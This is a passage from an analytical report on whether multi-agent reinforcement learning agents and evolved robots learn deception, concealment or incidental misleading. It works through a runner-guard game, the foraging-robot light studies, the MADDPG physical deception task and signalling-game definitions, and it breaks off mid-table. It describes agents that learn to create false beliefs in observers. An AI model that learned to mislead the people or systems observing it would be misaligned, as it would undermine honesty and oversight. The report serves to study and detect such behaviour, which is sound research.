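# Telling learned deception from the use of hidden information in multi-agent reinforcement learning

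## Hidden information, beliefs and four kinds of misleading behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, sometimes as partners and often as opponents, and one agent commonly has information that another lacks. Under these conditions, agents have learned to do things that look like deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists several examples, including programs that bluff at Texas Hold'em poker and AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II that feinted with troops in one place while it prepared an attack in another.

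Whether such behaviour is deception depends on how it came about. An agent may gain only because its opponent cannot see something. It may mislead the opponent by accident, through behaviour it learned for another purpose. Or it may have learned to mislead because doing so increased its reward. These cases are hard to tell apart because the agent's moves can be the same in all of them.

In this report, the sender is the agent whose message or visible action may change another agent's belief. The listener is the agent that observes the sender and acts on what it infers, even if the sender sends no message. A signal is any message or visible action from which a listener could learn something about the hidden facts.

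### Policies, rewards and self-play

An agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this total as

V = E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum, over all the steps of an episode, of the reward R for taking action a in state s. Nothing in the sum refers to what another agent believes. If misleading an opponent happens to bring more reward, training favours it on that account alone. If a policy misleads somebody and the reward stays the same, training neither encourages the misleading nor removes it.

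Partial observability means that an agent sees only part of the state of its environment. An agent in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it, and many places in the maze may look the same, so it has to keep a running estimate of where it is. With several agents, the setting becomes a partially observable game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as one where each agent receives its own observations instead of the full state. In Go, both players see every stone, but in Texas Hold'em players can't see each other's private cards and must reason about them from the betting.

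Many of these agents learn by self-play, playing against copies or past versions of themselves. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Playing older versions was meant to stop the agent from forgetting how to beat anything except its immediate predecessor. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness as overfitting to a single opponent. A policy therefore depends on the opponents it trained against, and a habit that made sense against one may have quite different effects on another.

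### A runner, a guard and two doors

The following game between a runner and a guard is small enough to work through by hand. A prize lies behind one of two doors, left or right, with equal probability. The runner sees which door it is, but the guard does not. The runner first steps left, steps right, or waits out of the guard's sight behind a wall. The guard then blocks one door. The runner can still reach either door, and goes to the one with the prize. The runner earns 1 if that door is free and 0 if it is blocked, and the guard earns 1 if it is blocked. In some versions, the guard sees the runner's first step. In some, a coin lies one step to the left, and the runner earns an extra 0.1 for picking it up.

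Before the first step the guard's belief that the prize is on the left is 0.5. ("Belief" here means a probability that guides the guard's choice of door, and implies nothing about a mind.) Suppose that 85 in 100 of the runners the guard has met stepped first towards the prize. Now a runner steps left. Bayes' rule takes the probability of that step if the prize is on the left, multiplies it by the prior belief, and divides by the total probability of seeing the step:

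(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does the same calculation for a sensor that is 85% accurate in reporting which of two rooms contains an object. The sensor has no payoff that depends on the answer, and its error rate is fixed. The guard's 0.85, by contrast, summarises the policies of earlier runners, and the current runner may follow a different policy. A guard can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly and still form a false belief, because the number it used does not fit this runner.

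If a runner makes the same first move wherever the prize is, the two likelihoods in the sum are equal and cancel, so the belief of a guard that knows the policy stays at 0.5. Game theorists call this pooling. The opposite is a separating policy, where each hidden state produces a different signal, so a listener that knows the policy can infer the state. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

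Four runners will serve as specimens.

The hider always waits behind the wall. The guard sees no step, so its belief stays at 0.5 and it picks a door at random. This is concealment, because the guard learns less than it would from a runner that set off in plain view, but learns nothing false. Concealment requires an act that the runner could have left out. If the guard cannot see steps in the first place, a runner can walk straight towards the prize and do just as well. That runner is only exploiting partial observability, because it benefits from the guard's limited view but did nothing to limit it.

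The coin collector always steps left because the coin lies there. It trained against a guard that could not see steps, so its first step had no effect on whether it won the prize, and the coin's extra 0.1 reward led it to learn the habit. Suppose the runner now faces a guard that sees steps and has learned to follow them. When the prize is on the right, the guard assigns probability 0.85 to the left door, goes there, and leaves the prize unguarded. When the prize is on the left, the same habit leads the guard to the correct door, and the runner loses the round. This is incidental misleading, because the guard's false belief in the first case played no part in the runner's training.

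The misdirector trained against a guard that follows the runner's steps, and it learned to step away from the prize because the guard's errors earned it reward. This is misdirection, behaviour that the runner learned because it moves the guard's belief away from the truth. Since the misdirector always steps away from the prize, its policy is separating, and a guard that learns this policy can win every round by going to the door the runner steps away from. The misdirector and its gullible guard are therefore not in equilibrium.

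The mixer steps left or right with equal probability, regardless of which door has the prize. If the guard chooses its door at random, neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies are in equilibrium. Some of the mixer's steps lead away from the prize, and a guard that habitually followed the mixer's steps would choose the wrong door after these. A guard that knows the mixer's policy learns nothing about the prize's location from any step.

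The runner does not need to randomise in so small a game. Waiting on the first step carries no penalty and the doors are equally likely, so always waiting hides as much as mixing does. Mixing becomes useful when one hidden state is more likely than another, or when a detour carries a penalty. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) analyses a larger game of this kind with both features. An attacker knows which of two goals is real and walks towards it through a network of paths, while a defender watches each move and commits resources to one goal or the other. In one example, the defender starts with a belief of 0.6 in the first goal and 0.4 in the second. An attacker bound for the second goal always takes the same deceptive path. An attacker bound for the first goal stays on that path with probability 2/3 and otherwise branches off early. If the attacker is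 still on the deceptive path after the branch, the two terms in Bayes' rule are 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the defender's belief in each goal is exactly 0.5 and gives it no reason to prefer either.

They also compared the equilibrium policy with two simpler styles of path. Ambiguity, which is roughly concealment, keeps both goals plausible for as long as possible, and exaggeration, which is roughly misdirection, heads for the decoy. On randomly generated 20 × 20 grids, the equilibrium policy did best, followed by ambiguity and then exaggeration.

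### What scores and recordings leave open

Experimenters usually have a curve of average reward over training and recordings of play. Neither is enough to identify which kind of behaviour each of the four runners shows.

A rising curve means that the policy now scores higher against its current opponents, but it doesn't show how. If the guard always followed the runner's step, the misdirector would win every round and the other three policies about half, so the score would distinguish the misdirector from the rest. In self-play, however, the guard keeps learning. Once it learns to go against the step, the misdirector wins far fewer rounds, and if the two reach equilibrium, the runner wins half of them, the same as the hider and the mixer.

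Equilibrium hides the value of misleading in another way. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles of the path-planning game. A defender knows which of two assets is real and divides its resources between that asset and a decoy, while an attacker watches the allocations and approaches. At equilibrium the defender's expected score was −16.68, and a defender that put everything on the real asset scored the same against the same attacker. Using the decoy improved the score only when the attacker was free to respond, since an attacker that recognised the straightforward defender could go directly to the real asset and push the score down to −20.6. An agent that randomises at equilibrium gets the same return from each action it mixes, so its reward cannot show what any one of them is for. Garrido-Merchán makes the related point that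 when agents exchange messages, an improvement in return does not by itself distinguish those that use an informative code from those that ignore their messages and coordinate by other means.

In one possible recording, the prize is on the right. The runner steps left, the guard goes left, and the runner doubles back and collects the prize. The coin collector, the misdirector and the mixer can all produce this recording, but the hider cannot.

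An observer with more recordings could tabulate the first step against the position of the prize. This would help, because the coin collector steps left in every round, the misdirector steps left only when the prize is on the right, and the mixer steps left half the time wherever the prize is. But the table only separates patterns of behaviour, and different causes can produce the same pattern. A fifth runner might have trained against a guard that couldn't see steps, in a version of the game where the coin always lay on the side away from the prize. It would step away from the prize in every round to get the coin, and its table would be identical to the misdirector's.

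The difficulty has a counterpart in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit any policy observed in a single fixed environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that several candidates can remain even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is permanent, because a reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes every policy optimal and so can never be ruled out by observation. But if two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in the observed environment and different behaviour optimal in others, an experimenter who can change the environment can tell them apart.

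A well-known experiment shows this happening with a real coin collector. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents learned to play a platform game in which the only reward was a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. They reached it competently, but when the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, agents ran past it to the end of the level, having apparently learned to move right. Every recording from training was consistent with both goals, getting the coin and moving right. The confusion came from the training conditions, and a fairly small change to them removed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that if the coin's position varied over the last fifth of the level during training, the agent then found coins anywhere.

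### Three questions for every case

Three questions follow from this, and each of the experiments and definitions in later sections has to face them.

1. Did the listener's belief move away from the truth?
2. Compared with what baseline?
3. Did the sender learn its policy because of that movement?

The answer to the question about belief can change from round to round under a single policy. In the example of Pan and colleagues, the attacker starts with a belief of 0.2 in asset 0 and 0.8 in asset 1. If asset 1 is real, the defender sends its first resources to asset 0 with probability 0.16, and the attacker's belief in the truth then drops from 0.8 to 0.47. In the other 84% of cases where asset 1 is real, the first allocation raises that belief to 0.92, so the average is about 0.85, higher than the initial 0.8. If asset 0 is real, sending the first resources to asset 0 raises the attacker's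 belief in the truth from 0.2 to 0.53. More generally, a listener that knows the sender's policy and applies Bayes' rule can end up further from the truth in a particular round, but on average its belief in the truth does not fall. Persistent error requires a listener with a wrong model of the sender, such as a guard that learned from one population of runners and then meets a coin collector. Belief is also hard to measure in practice, because a neural-network guard usually has no component labelled as its belief, and experimenters must often infer it from the door the guard chooses.

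The baseline is the situation with which the listener's belief or payoff is compared. Compared with the guard's prior belief of 0.5, the hider had no effect on the guard, but compared with a runner that sets off towards the prize in full view, it deprived the guard of a good clue. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the choice between them partly decides whether concealment counts as a harm. Pan and colleagues compared the defender's equilibrium score of −16.68 with its score of −20.6 in a game where everybody knows the real asset, a 19% improvement. This improvement is the value of having a secret and using it well. It does not isolate the value of the decoys, because a defender that sent no signal might also have done better than one whose secret was public.

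As for why an agent deceives, Pan and colleagues reserve the phrase "purposeful deception" for deception that improves the defender's performance, as opposed to deception for its own sake. *Deception in Differential Games* (2024) makes a similar distinction between work that includes the observer's belief in the objective and work that treats deception as a means of winning. In such studies, researchers compute the policy from the payoffs, so they know its purpose. A trained agent's policy has no such derivation to show its purpose. One approach, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises from work by Ward and colleagues, is to ask whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. If the guard were certain to stand at the wrong door, the coin collector would still step left for its coin, but the misdirector would have no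 reason to take its detour.

*AI Deception* uses three observable marks, rather than intention, to distinguish a strategy from a lucky error: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and it changes what the listener believes and does. The coin collector's step left recurs without fail and changes the guard's behaviour, but it is not linked to usefulness, since the runner steps left just as readily when that loses the round. The marks therefore sensibly rule it out. However, the fifth runner, whose coin always lay on the side away from the prize, shows all three marks, even though the guard's mistakes contributed nothing to its training. To distinguish that runner from the misdirector, an experimenter has to retrain both, with the coins in place, against a guard that cannot see. The fifth runner will again learn to step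 away from the prize, but the misdirector will not.

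## Robots and simulated agents that learned to hide a location

Two early experiments became standard examples of machines that learned to deceive. In the first, from 2007 and 2009, small robots competed for space beside a food source and could reveal its position with a light. In the second, from 2017, two simulated agents were given the target, one of two landmarks, and an opponent tried to infer it from their movements. In both experiments, the robots or agents could keep a location secret without giving their rivals any false beliefs.

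### Foraging robots with a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed ten simulated robots at random in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light that robots could see from anywhere, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison. Each robot also had a ring that could glow blue, which the others could see. Using the light didn't reduce a robot's score directly, but attracting other robots to the food could, because only eight fitted around it and they sometimes pushed each other away.

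A small neural network with 30 connection weights controlled each robot. The weights started at random and stayed fixed throughout a robot's life, so all the learning happened between generations. The experimenters ranked the robots by score, bred from the best fifth with some recombination and mutation, and repeated this for 500 generations in a population of 100 groups. Strictly speaking, this is artificial evolution, not reinforcement learning, but the score plays the same role as reward.

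The experiment had four versions. Each group had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the experimenters bred from either the best individuals or the best groups. In three versions, robots with working lights outscored control robots with disabled lights. In one of these, the experimenters bred from the best groups of clones. Robots in 12 of its 20 runs came to light up near the food and approach blue light, and in the other 8 they tended to light up near the poison.

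The exception was the version with unrelated robots and individual selection, where each robot competed with its neighbours. These robots lit up mostly when far from the food. In 17 of 20 runs they still tended to approach blue light, and they scored worse than robots without lights. Floreano and colleagues called this a "deceptive signaling strategy" and suggested that it had evolved to reduce competition at the food. On that reading, the light draws rivals to the wrong part of the arena.

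### How the light became a clue, and then a poorer one

The follow-up study supports a different reading. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first bred robots whose blue lights came on at random half the time, wherever the robots were. Selection could not shape this signal, but it soon became an unintended cue to the food's location, only because robots gathered there. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, more blue light came from that direction. From the tenth generation on, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

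The experimenters then let the light evolve along with everything else. To measure how much it revealed, they divided each robot's all-round view into quarters, ranked these from most to least blue light, and recorded the proportion of time steps p₁ to p₄ in which the food lay in each. The information index is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ p ln p.

The index equals 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same rank. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would score 0.12 if the food lay in its brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, so even at the peak, the light was only a modest clue to the food's location. The index then fell steeply until about generation 46 and settled at a low level above zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2%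 lit up for more than half of their time there.

Some information survived because the pressure to remove it weakened as it disappeared. Other robots are strongly drawn to the lights when they reveal a lot, so a robot that lights up beside the food soon loses its place. As the lights reveal less, the others respond less, and a robot that lights up there is less likely to be displaced. Mitri and colleagues checked whether a high mutation rate was also responsible by cutting the mutation and recombination rates a hundredfold after generation 250. Lighting near the food dropped by a third, but the information in the lights did not fall significantly, since more robots now gathered there.

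The index helps to distinguish concealment from misdirection because it measures how predictable the food's direction is from the light. Consistent misdirection, as in the runner-and-guard game, leaves that direction perfectly predictable. If the robots had always lit up on the side away from the food, the food would always have been in the dimmest quarter and the index would have been 1. The fall in the index therefore fits concealment much better than systematic misdirection. The robots' continued attraction to blue light also fits concealment better. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged 0.06 after generation 36, compared with 0.2 for the random lights. If the light had usually pointed the wrong way, selection should have favoured robots that avoided it. Particular lights far from the food may still have led particular robots astray.

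### From "deceptive" to "suppressed", and back again in the press

The researchers changed their wording as they learned more. Mitri's doctoral thesis on the same robots, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), reuses much of the 2007 text but removes the word "deceptive" from the passage on unrelated robots. Mitri writes in the introduction that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information instead. The 2009 paper also uses "conceal" and "suppress".

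Journalists mostly described the robots as lying or deceiving. Abrams, in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, retold the 2007 paper and had some basis for attributing the word "deceive" to Floreano. But Popular Science (2009) reported that the robots had "learned to lie to each other", and Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* said that they had evolved to deceive each other about the food. National Geographic used the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, although the article itself explains that the robots gave inadvertent cues and benefited from suppressing them.

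Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. The survey *AI Deception* counts hiding by ambiguity as dissimulation, a passive form of deception. By that definition, the headlines about robots deceiving are defensible. The word "lie" is harder to defend, because a robot that leaves its light off beside the food hasn't asserted anything.

### Robots that could not see the light

This evidence does not yet show that the robots went dark because other robots could see their light. The network settings that made a robot stop at the food may also have happened to switch off its light. As with the runners, the test is to train again with observers that cannot see the signal. Here, that means breeding robots that are blind to blue light while leaving the light itself free to evolve. They will still crowd around the food, and if they go dark there anyway, the darkness is a side effect.

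Mitri's thesis first reported this control, and *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) reported a larger version with groups of eight robots and 30 runs per condition. The larger version used the same reliability index as before, excluding moments when a robot could see no blue light. Among unrelated robots, the lights were significantly less reliable when robots could see them than when they could not. The blind robots' lights kept revealing where the food was because nothing selected against it. The loss of information was therefore an adaptation to being seen.

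In the same study, the experimenters also varied how closely related group members were, and the result supports the same conclusion. Helping a neighbour find food benefited a robot's own genes more when the group was more closely related. Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58).

The control does not rule out that sighted robots evolved to lure others as well as to switch off their lights. If they had evolved a lure, they would have produced more light at the poison or on the open floor than blind robots did. The published comparison between sighted and blind robots covers reliability and score. The unrelated sighted robots scored lower than the blind ones. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the suppressed information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the blind robots could not use the information in their lights either.

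Mitri's thesis suggests a better explanation for the loss. It puts the loss at 4.7% compared with robots whose lights the experimenters had disabled, and attributes it to the 2.3% of robots that chased or fled from blue light unusually strongly. These robots scored 0.01 on average, while robots mildly attracted to blue light did best, at 0.29. Random mutation keeps producing robots with this fault, which a blind robot cannot have. But the fault explains only part of the loss. If 2.3% of a population scored 0.01 and everyone else scored 0.29, the average would be only about 2% lower than if everyone scored 0.29. Misleading lights could account for some of the rest. There is good evidence that the robots learned concealment, but only weak evidence that they learned misdirection.

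### Two agents, two landmarks and an adversary

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task called physical deception and used it to test MADDPG, a training method in which each agent's estimate of future reward is based on every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The comparison method, DDPG, trains each agent without the other agents' observations and actions.

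The task later became a standard environment under the name simple_adversary, and Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_adversary.simple_adversary* sets out the rules exactly. In the usual version, two cooperating agents and one adversary move on a plane with two landmarks for 25 steps. The program picks one landmark at random as the target. Everyone observes the positions of the landmarks and of the other agents, but only the cooperating agents observe which landmark is the target. At each step the rewards depend on distances to the target:

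adversary's reward = −(adversary's distance)

each cooperating agent's reward = (adversary's distance) − (distance of the nearer cooperating agent)

Only one agent has to be at the target to satisfy the second term, so its partner can go elsewhere. In the 2017 experiments, the DDPG agents used this freedom poorly. One went straight to the target, followed by the adversary, while the other moved away. The MADDPG agents learned to cover one landmark each, which Lowe and colleagues describe as spreading out "so as to deceive the adversary".

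We can work out from the rewards whether spreading out creates a false belief. We let the landmarks be a distance D apart and ignore the time it takes to reach them.

| Final positions | Adversary's distance | Nearer agent's distance | Agents' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary follows an agent to the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent on each landmark, adversary has no clue | D/2 on average | 0 | D/2 |
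| One agent on each landmark, adversary wrongly trusts the decoy | D | 0 | D |
| Both agents and the adversary at the decoy | D | D | 0 |

If the agents divide up the landmarks without regard to which is the target, for example by each taking the closer one, their final positions are the same whichever landmark is the target. This is pooling, and an adversary that knows the policy keeps its belief at 0.5. Its expected distance from the target is D/2 at either landmark or anywhere on the line between them, and no other position is better. The agents have gained D/2 by keeping the adversary from forming a true belief. They could gain another D/2 by giving it a false one, but only if it kept trusting the decoy, and the adversary was also learning during training. Sending both agents to the decoy as a lure brings no more reward than giving the target away.

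Spreading out is therefore concealment, provided the agents pool, meaning that they behave the same way whichever landmark is the target. Covering both landmarks does not guarantee this. The adversary's observation lists the two agents in a fixed order, so if the first agent always took the target, the adversary could learn to follow that agent. The adversary in the 2017 experiments also had no memory. Its network received only the current observation, so it could not compare the agents' current positions with where they had been heading earlier. The agents may therefore not have been penalized for movements that would give the target away to a more capable observer.

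### The 94% and what it counts

Lowe and colleagues write that MADDPG agents "successfully deceive the adversary by covering all of the landmarks" in about 94% of episodes. Their detailed results define success differently, as coming within a small distance of the target. The 94.4% is thus the share of episodes in which a cooperating agent reached a place whose location it knew from the start. The adversary's success rate says more about hiding:

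| Training of agents / adversary | Agents reach target (2 landmarks) | Adversary reaches target (2 landmarks) | Adversary reaches target (4 landmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG / MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG / DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 19.8% |
| DDPG / MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 32.1% |
| DDPG / DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 35.8% |

With two landmarks, an adversary that doesn't know the target could reach it anywhere from 0 to 50% of the time, so rates of 39.2% and even 16.4% don't show that it held a false belief. An adversary that picks a landmark at random reaches the target half the time, while one that waits midway between the landmarks has the same expected distance from the target but never reaches it. Waiting midway is a realistic possibility, because in another task in the same paper, where one agent had to direct another to a landmark, badly trained agents ignored the messages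 and went to the middle. With four landmarks, the MADDPG adversary's 28.3% is close to the 25% expected from a random pick.

The reported results don't include how often the adversary went to the decoy. An adversary that simply doesn't know which location is the target should visit both about equally often, while one that has been misled should visit the decoy more often than the target.

Another result suggests that the agents did not hide the target perfectly. Lowe and colleagues also trained agents as ensembles, in which each agent had several sub-policies and used one at random in each episode, so that its opponents had to cope with more variety. Against ordinary agents, an ordinary adversary spent an average of 4.25 frames per episode at the target, and an ensemble adversary spent 5.55. Against ensemble agents, the ensemble adversary averaged only 4.44. If it had just been better at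 moving around, it should have kept more of its advantage. It is more likely that the ordinary agents' positions contained some clue to the target that an adversary with broader training could use.

Later papers describe the same behaviour in other terms. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) says that the agents should cover the landmarks so that the adversary "does not know which one is the true target", which describes the aim as keeping the adversary ignorant. *MAVIPER* (2022) scores the agents on whether they cover all the targets at once, a measure that makes no reference to belief. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes the aim as coordinating to block the adversary. In Farama's code, however, the agents pass through one another, so an agent standing on the decoy can't block the adversary.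 It can affect the adversary only through what the adversary sees.

### The control nobody has published

That feature of the code makes it likely that the agents learned to spread out because doing so affected the adversary, but this has not been tested. The adversary observes eight numbers, four for the positions of the landmarks and four for the positions of the cooperating agents. A simple test would be to set the last four to zero, retrain all three agents from scratch several times, and count how often the cooperating agents still covered the decoy.

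The average reward would do little to distinguish the two cases. Agents trained against a blind adversary would again earn about D/2, as they did by spreading out in front of an adversary that could see, but now only because the adversary has no information about the target. Their movements should change, however, because the second agent no longer gains anything from standing on the decoy. If the pair spread out because of the adversary, they should now do so much less often. If they kept doing it, it would be a side effect, perhaps of having learned to take one landmark each as a convenient division of labour. The adversary would have to be blind from the start of training, because if it were blinded only afterwards, the agents would carry on with what they had already learned.

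Nobody appears to have published this control for physical deception. Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*, the documentation for the current version, describes a setting that limits how many other agents each agent can see. But the limit applies to every agent, so the cooperating agents would also lose sight of each other and, according to the documentation, may then be unable to coordinate. If they stopped spreading out, an experimenter could not tell whether losing sight of each other was the cause.

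Most research since 2017 has assumed that the task involves deception and built on that assumption. Ghiya and Sycara (2020) trained larger teams in two stages to deceive an adversary. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) uses the task to test methods that infer agents' goals from behaviour. Its adversary receives the usual eight numbers, and it compares the methods by cumulative reward. The closest recent work on changing the listener uses a different task. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), an agent crosses a grid towards a secret goal while an observer learns to predict where it is going. The designers built that agent to mislead, so the experiment can show how well misleading works against an observer that improves, but not why an agent would learn to mislead unprompted.

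## The definition from signalling games

Whether the robots that went dark near the food were deceiving the others depends on the definition of deception. Philosophers have traditionally required that a deceiver intentionally cause a false belief, which excludes both robots and fireflies. Many biologists replace intention with benefit, so that a signal is functionally deceptive if it misleads the listener and the sender gains from sending it. The most influential precise version of this definition is in Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010). In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis accept the general idea but argue that Skyrms defined both "mislead" and "benefit" too broadly.

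### The game and the definition

David Lewis (not the Lewis who wrote with Fallis) described the underlying game in 1969. The world is in one of several states. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The listener sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each player's payoff depends on the state and the act, not on which signal was sent. Signals have no meaning at first but acquire one from how the sender uses them. In Lewis's examples, both players want the same act, so a code with a separate signal for each state suits them both. Skyrms added games in which the players' interests partly conflict.

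Skyrms measures the information that a signal M carries about a state S as

log₂ Pr(S | M) − log₂ Pr(S),

which is positive if the signal raises the probability of S and negative if it lowers it. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. It deceives if the misinformation is systematic and benefits the sender at the listener's expense. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write out the condition about payoffs: the sender must earn more, and the listener less, than they would have earned if the listener had known the state and chosen its own best act.

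One of Skyrms's games shows how this works. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an imaginary species in which a female signals her type and a male then chooses where to mate. There are three types of female, all equally common. In each cell below, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

| Type of female | Land (A1) | Water (A2) | Beach (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial (S1) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
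| Amphibious (S2) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic (S3) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Without any signal, the male does best in the water, where he earns 6.7 on average, compared with 5.3 on the beach and 3.3 on land. Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females both send M1 and aquatic females send M2. If the male receives M2, he knows the female is aquatic and chooses the water. If he receives M1, his probabilities for the three types are (1/2, 1/2, 0). He would then earn 5 on average on land or in the water and 8 on the beach, so he chooses the beach. Every female earns 10, the most she can, and the male can't do better with the signals he gets, so the two policies are in equilibrium.

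When an amphibious female sends M1, the male's probability that she is terrestrial, which is false, rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so M1 carries about 0.58 bits in favour of a false state. She earns 10 and he earns 8. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, and she would have earned 2 and he would have earned 10. M1 therefore meets all of Skyrms's conditions, and by symmetry it also meets them when a terrestrial female sends it.

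### Ruling out a false state

The male's probability for "amphibious", the true type, also rose from 1/3 to 1/2. He learned from M1 that the female was not aquatic, and the other two types were still equally likely. Fallis and Lewis compare this to a street performer who has hidden a ball under one of three cups. If you lift the third cup and find nothing, your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the male's did. The probability of one wrong cup has gone up, but nobody would say that you had been misled.

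Whenever there are three or more states, ruling out a false one raises the probability of another false one, so Skyrms's test counts it as misinformation. The test also gives odd results for sequences of evidence. Suppose S1 is true and the listener starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Evidence that moves the listener to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misinformation because the probability of S2 rises. Evidence that then restores equal thirds also counts, because the probability of S3 rises. The same is true if the second piece of evidence instead moves the listener to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Yet in that case the two pieces of misinformation together improve the listener's beliefs, since they raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones.

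Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads only if it makes the listener's probabilities less accurate overall. Specialists disagree about how to measure accuracy. The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the true state, while the Brier rule adds up the squared errors for all the states. But M1 made the male's probabilities more accurate by every measure they have proposed. M1 is a case of concealment, since the female withholds which of two types she is without pointing him to the wrong one.

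### Compared with what?

Skyrms measures benefit and harm against what would happen if the listener knew the true state, so any gain from the listener's ignorance counts as a benefit, even if the signal did not cause it. The runner who walks straight towards the prize, unseen by the guard, wins half the rounds and would win none if the guard knew where the prize was. The runner therefore counts as benefiting and the guard as harmed, although the runner is only exploiting partial observability. If the comparison is instead with a listener who receives no signal, only the signal's own effect counts, and the unseen runner has no benefit by this measure.

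Fallis and Lewis built a game in which the two comparisons give different results. It has only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers, and silence works best for both.

| Type of female | Land (A1) | Water (A2) | Beach (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial (S1) | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious (S2) | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females send M1 with probability 3/4 and M3 with probability 1/4. Amphibious females send M1 and M2 with probability 3/8 each and M3 with probability 1/4. After M1, the male believes the female is terrestrial with probability 2/3 and chooses land. After M2, he knows she is amphibious and chooses the water. After M3, his probability that she is terrestrial stays at 1/2, and he chooses the beach, which is the safe option.

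When an amphibious female sends M1, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the signal is misleading by any measure. She earns 4 and the male earns 0, whereas if he were fully informed, she would earn 0 and he would earn 10. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, but she could have earned 12 by sending M3. Across both types, the females' policy earns 8.3 on average, which is more than the 6 from always revealing the type but well below the 12 from always sending the same signal.

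Fallis and Lewis conclude that M1 may be just a mistake, which the benefit requirement was supposed to rule out. They also check whether the mistake would last, using a standard model of evolution called the replicator dynamics. In this model, a sender uses a signal more often if it earns more than the average for that state, and less often if it earns less. An amphibious female averages 4.5 and M1 earns her 4, so M1 should become rarer. Many reinforcement-learning methods make a similar comparison when they adjust a policy, so training should remove M1 as well.

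The full-information baseline can also miss deception. In another of their games, three types of female have only two signals between them.

| Type of female | Land (A1) | Water (A2) | Beach (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial (S1) | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Amphibious (S2) | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Aquatic (S3) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Terrestrial females send M1 and the other two types send M2. The male goes to the land after M1 and to the beach after M2. An amphibious female earns only 2 when he goes to the beach but 5 when she sends M1, so she gradually sends M1 more often. Once she sends it in 2/7 of her rounds, the probabilities after M1 are 7/9 for terrestrial, 2/9 for amphibious and 0 for the third type. When she sends M1, it therefore lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9, and the male goes to the land and earns nothing. The misleading signal spreads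 because of the male's response, but Skyrms's definition excludes it because a fully informed male would have given her 10.

This table compares an amphibious female's use of M1 in the three games with both baselines. The payoffs for a listener without a signal come from his best act given only the prior probabilities.

| Game | Probability of the truth | Payoffs after M1 | Listener knows the type | Listener gets no signal |
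|---|---|---|---|---|
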